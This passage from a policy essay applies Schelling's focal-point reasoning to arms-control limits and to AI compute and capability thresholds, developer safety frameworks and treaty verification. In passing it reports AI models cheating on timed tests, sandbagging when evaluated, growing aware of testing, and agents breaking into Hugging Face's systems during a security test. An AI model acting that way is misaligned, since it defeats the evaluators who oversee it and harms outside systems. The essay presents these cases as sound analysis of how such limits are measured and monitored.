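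Each side counted the other's forces mainly by satellite. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators agreed to count a missile as having multiple warheads if either side had tested its type with them, which made counting easier. Much of the quarrelling was over the rule that each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile. This limit sounded like a difference in kind, but the treaty defined a new type partly by changes of more than 5 per cent in size or weight. The United States said the Soviet SS-25 was a forbidden second type, while the Soviet Union said it was a permitted modernisation of an older missile.

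In May 1986, Ronald Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II, which limited each side to 1,320 multiple-warhead missile launchers and bombers with cruise missiles. That November, the United States openly exceeded the limit by equipping another B-52 with cruise missiles. The limit lasted seven years because each side could see that the other was complying and could retaliate on its own if it wasn't, and it ended when the United States no longer wanted it.

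### Enrichment at 3.67 per cent

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. In the 2015 nuclear agreement with six other governments and the European Union, Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for fifteen years.

For years the United States demanded that Iran enrich no uranium at all. Zero was the more conspicuous limit, but Iran would not accept it. The negotiators reached agreement only by moving to an odd-looking number that suited reactor fuel.

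The International Atomic Energy Agency measured enrichment at Iran's plants with instruments and samples. It reported the results to all the parties, who could restore United Nations sanctions if Iran cheated. Those reports were close to a public signal. In the agreement's first years, the agency found no breach of the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit. Iran twice slightly exceeded a separate limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, and corrected this by sending some abroad.

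The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In July 2019 Iran announced that it would exceed the 3.67 per cent limit, and it enriched uranium to about 4.5 per cent. It stayed near that level for some eighteen months before moving to 20 per cent and then 60 per cent in 2021. Schelling's fifth premise suggests that Iran would move further once it had left the agreed figure, and eventually it did. But Iran moved in a few large, announced steps rather than in small increments, to put pressure on governments that knew what it was doing.

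### 1,550 warheads after the treaty

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons and inspected each other's bases, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). If one side exceeded the limit, the other could add warheads too.

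Both governments said they had met the limits by 2018, although Russia disputed the American figures. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats Moscow's complaint that the United States had improperly excluded converted launchers and bombers from its count and was 101 over one of the limits. As with SALT II, there was room to dispute what counted toward a clear numerical limit.

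Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps, as The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* recounts. Without inspections, the United States could say only that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, in a compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspectors at Russian bases would have given American officials much better evidence.

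In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but later declined the formal proposal, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign ministry had said the day before that neither side was bound any longer. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

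It is uncertain whether either side has kept to 1,550 since then. LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026) reports estimates by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, of 1,796 deployed warheads for Russia and about 1,770 for the United States. These estimates are for January 2026, before the treaty expired, and do not follow its counting rules, so they do not show a violation. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that 1,370 of the American warheads were on missiles, 300 were at bomber bases, and about 100 were short-range bombs in Europe. Under the treaty, the bombs in Europe would not count and each bomber would count as one warhead, so the United States was probably below 1,550.

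Russia could change its total quickly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that it could add hundreds of warheads to missiles it has already deployed. Satellites would not detect them, so Lavrov's condition depends on warheads that neither side can now count well. It may hold mainly because a larger arsenal is expensive or takes time to prepare. In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

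### Where the numbers came from

Negotiators chose all of these numbers, but in three cases governments observed them, or promised to, without a treaty in force. The Soviet Union and the United States observed the 150-kiloton limit and parts of SALT II, and Russia has conditionally promised to observe the limit of 1,550. Once negotiators had set a figure, governments could maintain it through their conduct and the threat of retaliation. This fits Schelling's argument, which is much stronger on how parties find a limit than on how they keep one.

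Open agreement also let governments define what they were counting. Rivals would have to guess whether a tacit limit of 35,000 tons included fuel, or how a tacit limit of 1,550 warheads applied to bombers. The treaties could allow for small accidents and give governments a forum for complaints about suspicious ones.

Shared measurement matters most where a small excess is both useful and hard to detect. The 150-kiloton ceiling on nuclear tests survived large measurement errors because a slightly larger test gained a country little. The Iran agreement's enrichment cap was precise, and an international agency monitored it closely, but the agreement still broke down after the United States left. The Washington treaty, SALT II and the Iran agreement all broke down through open decisions, which could have ended a ban just as easily, and not through a series of small violations. Small violations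 did occur, however, such as the building of overweight cruisers.

Numerical limits that arose between rivals without any negotiation are hard to find. Lyndon Johnson and Nikita Khrushchev came close in 1964, when they announced cuts in the production of material for nuclear weapons without signing a treaty, but they had exchanged letters beforehand and did not adopt a common figure. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev went further with reciprocal announcements, but their main commitments covered whole categories, such as all ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. The lack of a clear example is what Schelling's claim would predict, though tacit limits often go unrecorded.

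## AI limits set at points on a scale

AI progress can't be counted in whole units the way warheads can, but governments and AI companies have still set thresholds for it. Some are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and others on what a model can do. Most trigger safety duties and do not forbid anyone to go further. Developers have already crossed several.

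### Steady growth and sudden rises

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 about a year later. A government setting a limit on this scale would have little reason to choose 165 over 166. Even 150 is a round number only because Epoch assigned that score to GPT-5 when it set the scale.

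A single test can give a very different impression of how fast AI is improving. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Steady improvement can produce a leap like this if the test gives no partial credit. Suppose each problem has ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will solve 0.6 per cent of the problems. At 80 per cent per step it will solve 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will solve 60 per cent. Marking the steps separately would show only the steady rise from 60 to 95 per cent.

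In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of the jumps. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They could also make image-processing models appear to improve suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

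But partial credit may be the wrong measure for a limit. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found jumps that remained under continuous scoring. They compared models by their error in predicting text during pretraining, the initial stage of training. On several tasks, models did no better than chance until that error fell below a certain value.

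*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a similar pattern in newer models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and lower is better. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

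A leap at 0.76 might have made a good boundary if rivals had known about it in advance, but they learned about it from a model that had already made the leap.

### A first success can be a matter of luck

One way to set a limit in kind on an ability is to name a feat that no model has yet managed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. In 2026 a model completed the whole attack for the first time, in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later test, a model completed it in 6 of 10.

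When a "first" occurs depends partly on how often the testers try. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred. The rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. If two equally able models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time.

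A rule against models that can complete the attack would therefore have to specify a maximum success rate, and a limit of 5 per cent is hardly more conspicuous than one of 10. A limit of zero is less useful here than it was for gas, because one gas shell proves that an army has used gas, but no number of failures proves that a model cannot succeed. Even a model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

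### How far apart measurements can be

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task would take them if the model had a 50% chance of completing it. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

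How testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model appears to pass eight of the ten longest tasks but cheated on four of those eight. Its success rate is 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, 67 per cent if the testers discard those attempts, and 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure. The first two figures put its time horizon above the length of these tasks, and the third puts it below.

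METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 24 times its lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in June 2026, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. By comparison, yield estimates for a single Soviet nuclear test spanned a factor of 4, and seismologists could narrow that range by combining methods. Rivals would have to agree on a rule for counting a model's cheating on tests, because more testing will not settle the question, just as weighing a cruiser again would not settle whether its tonnage includes fuel.

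Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize gave Astra 62.7 per cent with its standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. If a limit had been set at 80 per cent, Astra would have been below it with the first software and above it with the second.

Some measurement errors make a model seem less capable than it is. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on dangerous abilities, OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model. A model may become more capable after a test if somebody gives it better tools, whereas a warhead does not become more powerful after an inspection. OpenAI also lists "sandbagging" as a danger, meaning that a model performs differently in a test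 than in real use. Pachocki expects newer models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute is much easier to measure than ability. A common approximation is six times the number of a model's parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 9 × 10^24 FLOP if it trains on 15 trillion tokens, and about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP if it trains on 17 trillion.

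The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Models below the threshold do not automatically face these duties. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, but those duties do not depend on training compute.

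California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both original training and later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice.

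The gap between Europe and the American states resembles Schelling's puzzle about naming a sum of money, in which several powers of ten were plausible answers. Precedent narrowed the choice in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure later that year.

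A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to greater capability as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with an eighth of the compute, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs routinely pass the threshold, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The EU law partly allows for these changes by letting the Commission revise the figure or designate a model that falls below it.

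Developers have less reason to stay just under these thresholds than navies had for building cruisers just under 10,000 tons. Passing 10^25 FLOP brings paperwork and testing, which cost little compared with training a leading model. Each law also has a public authority to enforce it, so no developer has to guess whether a rival will punish a violation. Schelling never denied that a government can apply an arbitrary point on a scale to companies within its jurisdiction, which is what compute thresholds show.

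### What developers said they would do

Several AI companies have set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to act. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes these promises as "if-then commitments". The company promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary.

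Karnofsky noticed that the early thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. This had not mattered much, because a model that failed easy tests was below the threshold on almost any reading. Once models passed those tests, a company would have to decide what its threshold meant. He proposed writing down the hardest practical test in advance, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. He argued that if a model passed, its developer should act as if it could cause a catastrophe, even though it might not be able to.

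OpenAI's framework has two levels. A High ability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a "qualitatively new threat vector". OpenAI describes Critical as a difference in kind, but its definition for cybersecurity relies on differences of degree. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. A group of OpenAI's leaders reviews the test results and makes what the framework calls a holistic judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and says the Critical one seems extremely high.

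The response to a Critical model was much clearer. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

### Astra crosses the line

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

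OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which agents based on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

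OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The evidence was strong but did not match the definition exactly. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI could have objected that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, but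 it treated the threshold as met, which shows that developers do not always read a vague threshold in their own favour.

The promise to halt development held less well. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI could call this compliance, since it had specified stronger safeguards and stopped the work that lacked them. But it specified many of those safeguards only after evidence of a Critical model emerged, and it alone judged whether they were sufficient. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports.

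Whether safeguards are sufficient is also a question of degree. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past its refusals at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including software that monitors for abuse, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for sufficiency.

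OpenAI had already loosened its rules once. Fortune (2025) reported that the company used to rule out releasing any model above "medium risk", and that its new framework would let it consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that following would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI justified the release of Astra by its safeguards and did not rely on this clause.

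However, OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities.

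In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had reached the threshold for them. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

The next difficult case was one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026, automated tests could no longer rule this out, because Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. According to the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked whether the model could probably fill such a job within three months, given better supporting tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could do so already.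 Anthropic then questioned the last five again. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so in the final count none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

The five may well have misunderstood the question. But Anthropic described no similar follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom might have misunderstood it in the opposite direction. Checking only the answers that would have triggered a threshold makes the company less likely to find that it has crossed one.

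Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3 relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports, and it drops the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to pause, which had depended on how Anthropic's models compared with its own safeguards, now also depends on what other companies are doing.

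Even so, Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek technology article that draws on a TechCrunch report.

### Haggling, or promises nobody enforces

These cases at first look like Schelling's negotiator retreating from 50 per cent to 49 and then 48. OpenAI initially ruled out releasing models above medium risk, then later released a Critical model with safeguards. The comparison between the two positions is rough because the company also redefined its levels in 2025. Anthropic's employees had to decide how close a model was to replacing a junior colleague, and on that sort of question one more small step always seems tolerable.

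But the clearest promises did not last best, which suggests that the lack of clear boundaries was not the main problem. Anthropic's pledge to pause was close to all-or-none, and the company abandoned it openly in a published document. "Halt further development" is about as simple as "no gas", and OpenAI changed it to a partial halt. Neither company gave up its limit through a series of steps too small to notice.

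No rival had a reason to enforce either promise. By contrast, the United States could answer larger Soviet tests with larger tests of its own, and both governments knew it. No AI company had said that it would respond if Anthropic dropped its pledge, and Anthropic had not made the pledge in exchange for a similar one. OpenAI's clause about rivals comes closest to a threat, since a company that releases a dangerous model might lose some of its advantage if OpenAI follows. But the clause reads more like permission to follow than a warning, and its conditions make a quick response unlikely. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Without that knowledge, a company cannot reward a rival for restraint or punish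 it for a lack of restraint.

The weakness of unenforced promises therefore explains more of this record than haggling does. But gradual progress made the promises easier to bend, because each company could decide when it had reached a threshold. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out a Critical model to naming one, and it restarted its largest training run during that time. If the threshold had been an event that outsiders could see, the company would have had less control over the timing.

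The break-in at Hugging Face was an event of that kind. OpenAI says it immediately paused research use of its leading models whenever they could run code or reach the internet through their tools. It had not stopped as broadly or as quickly in response to test results alone. One incident cannot show that clear events restrain companies better than scores do, especially because a break-in at another company also brings legal trouble and bad publicity. The two companies' policies are also too few and too closely related to support a general rule about voluntary limits.

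### A shared limit on perplexity

OpenAI has since proposed that several developers observe a shared numerical limit. Pachocki wants them to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He gives no figure for the limit.

Pachocki's own scale does contain a point that stands out. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of about 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct next tokens is one-half. This point is within the range where Pachocki expects new abilities to appear. Two developers who had to guess each other's limit might well both think of it.

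The number 2 would not mean the same thing to both developers. Suppose their models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 760, but one developer's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800. The first model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 and the second 0.95. The developers could correct for this by measuring error per character, but they would also need to test their models on the same text. InfoCom points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from tests on its private code.

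A limit on perplexity would also miss much of what makes models more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A cap just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted almost all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, and it is one reason he would combine perplexity with other measures. Mowshowitz still thinks the figure is worth publishing. He quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for slowing progress, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

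In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Altman wrote the same day that these limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow. Schelling would have seen a risk in announcing beforehand that a limit may later rise, since rivals may start preparing for the next limit before they have settled on the first.

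Pachocki's version offers some protection, because developers could pass the first limit only after a specific achievement, such as finding a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. That achievement would justify passing the first limit but not the next, just as the marsh justified only one move by the retreating army. This condition would help only if rivals agreed on when somebody had met it. OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

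## Conditions under which rivals could hold to an AI limit of degree

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, they would also have to stop everyone else from exceeding the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let others carry on, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore face the problem Hoffman and colleagues modelled, in which several parties have to punish a violation together and each relies on its own estimate of what happened.

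### Two estimates of one training run

In a hypothetical example, two governments agree to sanction any country that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A third country then finishes a large training run. Neither government has inspectors there, so each estimates the size of the run from satellite images and intelligence reports.

Their estimates can differ widely even if both have counted the chips correctly. Suppose both know that the data centre holds 25,000 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. One government thinks the run lasted 60 days with the chips working at 30 per cent of full speed, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The other thinks it lasted 150 days at 50 per cent, which comes to 1.6 × 10^26. The first concludes that the country kept to the limit, and the second that it didn't.

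Suppose each estimate can be too high or too low by up to a factor of 3, with every error in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Before making their estimates, the governments consider every size of run equally likely on the same scale. Each will impose sanctions only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too, because sanctions by one country alone would hurt its own companies and achieve little.

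As in Hoffman and colleagues' example, a government whose estimate falls exactly on the limit is only 50 per cent sure that the other will act, so it does nothing. It becomes two-thirds sure at an estimate of about 1.5 × 10^26. The other government will also wait for that figure, so the first now has to wait for 2.2 × 10^26. The threshold for acting rises by a factor of about 1.5 with each round of reasoning. After six rounds, neither government would act on an estimate below 1.1 × 10^27, about eleven times the agreed limit.

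Governments could also reach the same result through experience, as the players in Hoffman and colleagues' simulations did. The line would rise faster if large runs were rarer than small ones, because a high estimate would then more likely be an overestimate. If estimates were accurate to a factor of 1.3, like the best measurements of nuclear tests, the line would still rise by 10 per cent a round, reaching eleven times the limit after about 25 rounds.

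The limit would stay at 10^26 instead of rising if both governments had agreed to act on a single public estimate from an inspectorate, even if that estimate were no more accurate than their own.

A shared figure can still be wrong. If it too can be off by up to a factor of 3, a country that trains a model with half the permitted compute has an 18 per cent chance of facing sanctions, and one that uses twice the permitted compute has an 18 per cent chance of escaping them. A cautious country would stay below a third of the limit.

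The two governments could also pool their estimates into a shared figure. The geometric mean of 3.8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 is about 7.8 × 10^25, so they would agree not to act. But a government that wanted to protect a friendly country could report a low estimate, and both would have to reveal something about their sources.

### What inspectors would need to see

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would give rivals shared measurements. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

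Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, two years to perform 10^24 and two centuries to perform 10^26. A developer therefore could not do a large run on the chips it was allowed to keep elsewhere unless it secretly linked many small clusters, which the draft also forbids.

The rule about clusters would help in the example above. The two governments disagreed about how much computing the third country had done, but both knew that it had 25,000 chips in one place. If it had not declared them, it would have broken the treaty whichever estimate was right. The governments would need to answer a yes-or-no question, and few honest mistakes could make 25,000 chips look like 16.

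For declared runs, the developer would submit its code, data and a compute estimate before starting. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse, so neither would have to guess whether the other was willing to say no. The draft is also meant to prevent disputes over measurement like those navies had over tonnage. Chips can perform more operations per second at lower numerical precision, so inspectors would count either total operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever was higher.

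Hidden training runs are harder to monitor. The draft relies partly on American and Chinese intelligence services to find them, and those services' estimates would be private. If the evidence for a secret data centre were weak, the problem in the example could return.

Inspection on this scale would also be expensive and intrusive, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of sensitive information. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

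### Choosing a number

Announcing a round number is much easier than inspecting data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several proposed treaty thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, suggested 10^21 FLOP, and others suggested 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. All are powers of ten, but the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Schelling's respondents had the same trouble settling on one round number when asked to name a sum of money.

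A government could settle the limit by announcing one figure, as long as its rival did not announce another. It would probably choose a figure that suited it. A country with many chips has more to lose from a low cap on compute than a country with fewer chips and more efficient training methods. An announcement would also only help the rivals find a limit, not hold to it. In the example, both governments already knew the limit was 10^26, and the line they would enforce still rose.

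Size is worth measuring because the AI models that have made the most striking progress have been large, and an outsider can ask how big a model is, much as one might ask whether a weapon is nuclear. Some writers have suggested that size is the natural line for AI, but this does not show at what size to draw it. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. These models are too close together for any gap between them to separate large models from small ones, and observers whose estimates could be off by a factor of 3 could not reliably rank them.

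Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit compute instead because it is easier to define and measure. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. This is nearly the opposite of Schelling's advice, but the two positions are compatible because Schelling was advising rivals who could barely communicate, whereas Scher and colleagues assume that governments will negotiate the number and write down how to count compute.

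### A ceiling far below the danger

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a catastrophically dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set their ceiling slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Such a model may already exist for cyberattacks, since OpenAI has classed Astra as Critical.

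A low ceiling makes joint enforcement easier if small violations gain a country little. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, a training run becomes dangerous at 10^26, and each government's estimate of a run can be off by up to a factor of three. A country that complied would never appear to have used more than 3 × 10^24, and one that reached 10^26 would never appear to have used less than about 3.3 × 10^25. If small violations weren't worthwhile and countries did only one or the other, the two governments would always agree on which had happened. There would then be a gap between permitted and forbidden runs, which the scale itself does not provide.

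A country could still choose a run of 5 × 10^24, hoping that at least one government would mistake it for a smaller one. But the rivals could tolerate missing that violation, for much the same reason that the superpowers could tolerate a 160-kiloton test. A limit of 10^26 in the same circumstances would allow no margin for error.

A low ceiling has the drawback of forbidding people to make things that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft would let people go on using these models, since nobody can recall the ones that developers have published, but it would ban further training on them above 10^23 FLOP. Companies and voters who see no danger in today's models would have good reason to object, which makes it harder to get governments to accept a lower ceiling, even though it would be easier to enforce once they did.

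### When the same number means more

Better training methods would also shrink the margin between the limit and the danger level. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a limit set at a hundredth of the danger level would lose its whole margin in a little over four years.

Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7, according to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A second discovery of that size would reduce the four-year margin to less than two and a half years, perhaps with little warning. Developers can also improve a trained model's results by letting it do more computing when it answers a question, which a limit on training compute would not cover.

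Governments could keep up with improving methods by cutting the limit to a third each year, from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 and then to 1.1 × 10^23. The new figures would not be round, but they would follow from a formula that both sides knew, like a wage claim based on the cost of living. The rivals would then have to agree on the rate. If one thought that methods improved by a factor of 2 a year and the other by a factor of 4, the limits they favored would differ by a factor of 8 after three years. Cutting the limit to a third each year would also bring it to about 10^22 after four years, and inspectors would then need to monitor computers owned by individuals and small businesses.

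Under MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so a government that benefited from the old thresholds could restore them by refusing approval.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable in general. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

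These rules would add limits in kind to the limit of degree, which would help keep the number's meaning stable. The list of techniques is fairly clear, because a technique is either on it or not. The boundary of forbidden research is much less clear. A method that makes better use of data in a medical model might also help a developer build a better general one, and the researchers may not know this at the start. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on compute alone would fail. If they are right about the pace of progress, rivals who wanted a lasting limit would have to accept limits on techniques and research as well as on compute.

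### Banning any amount

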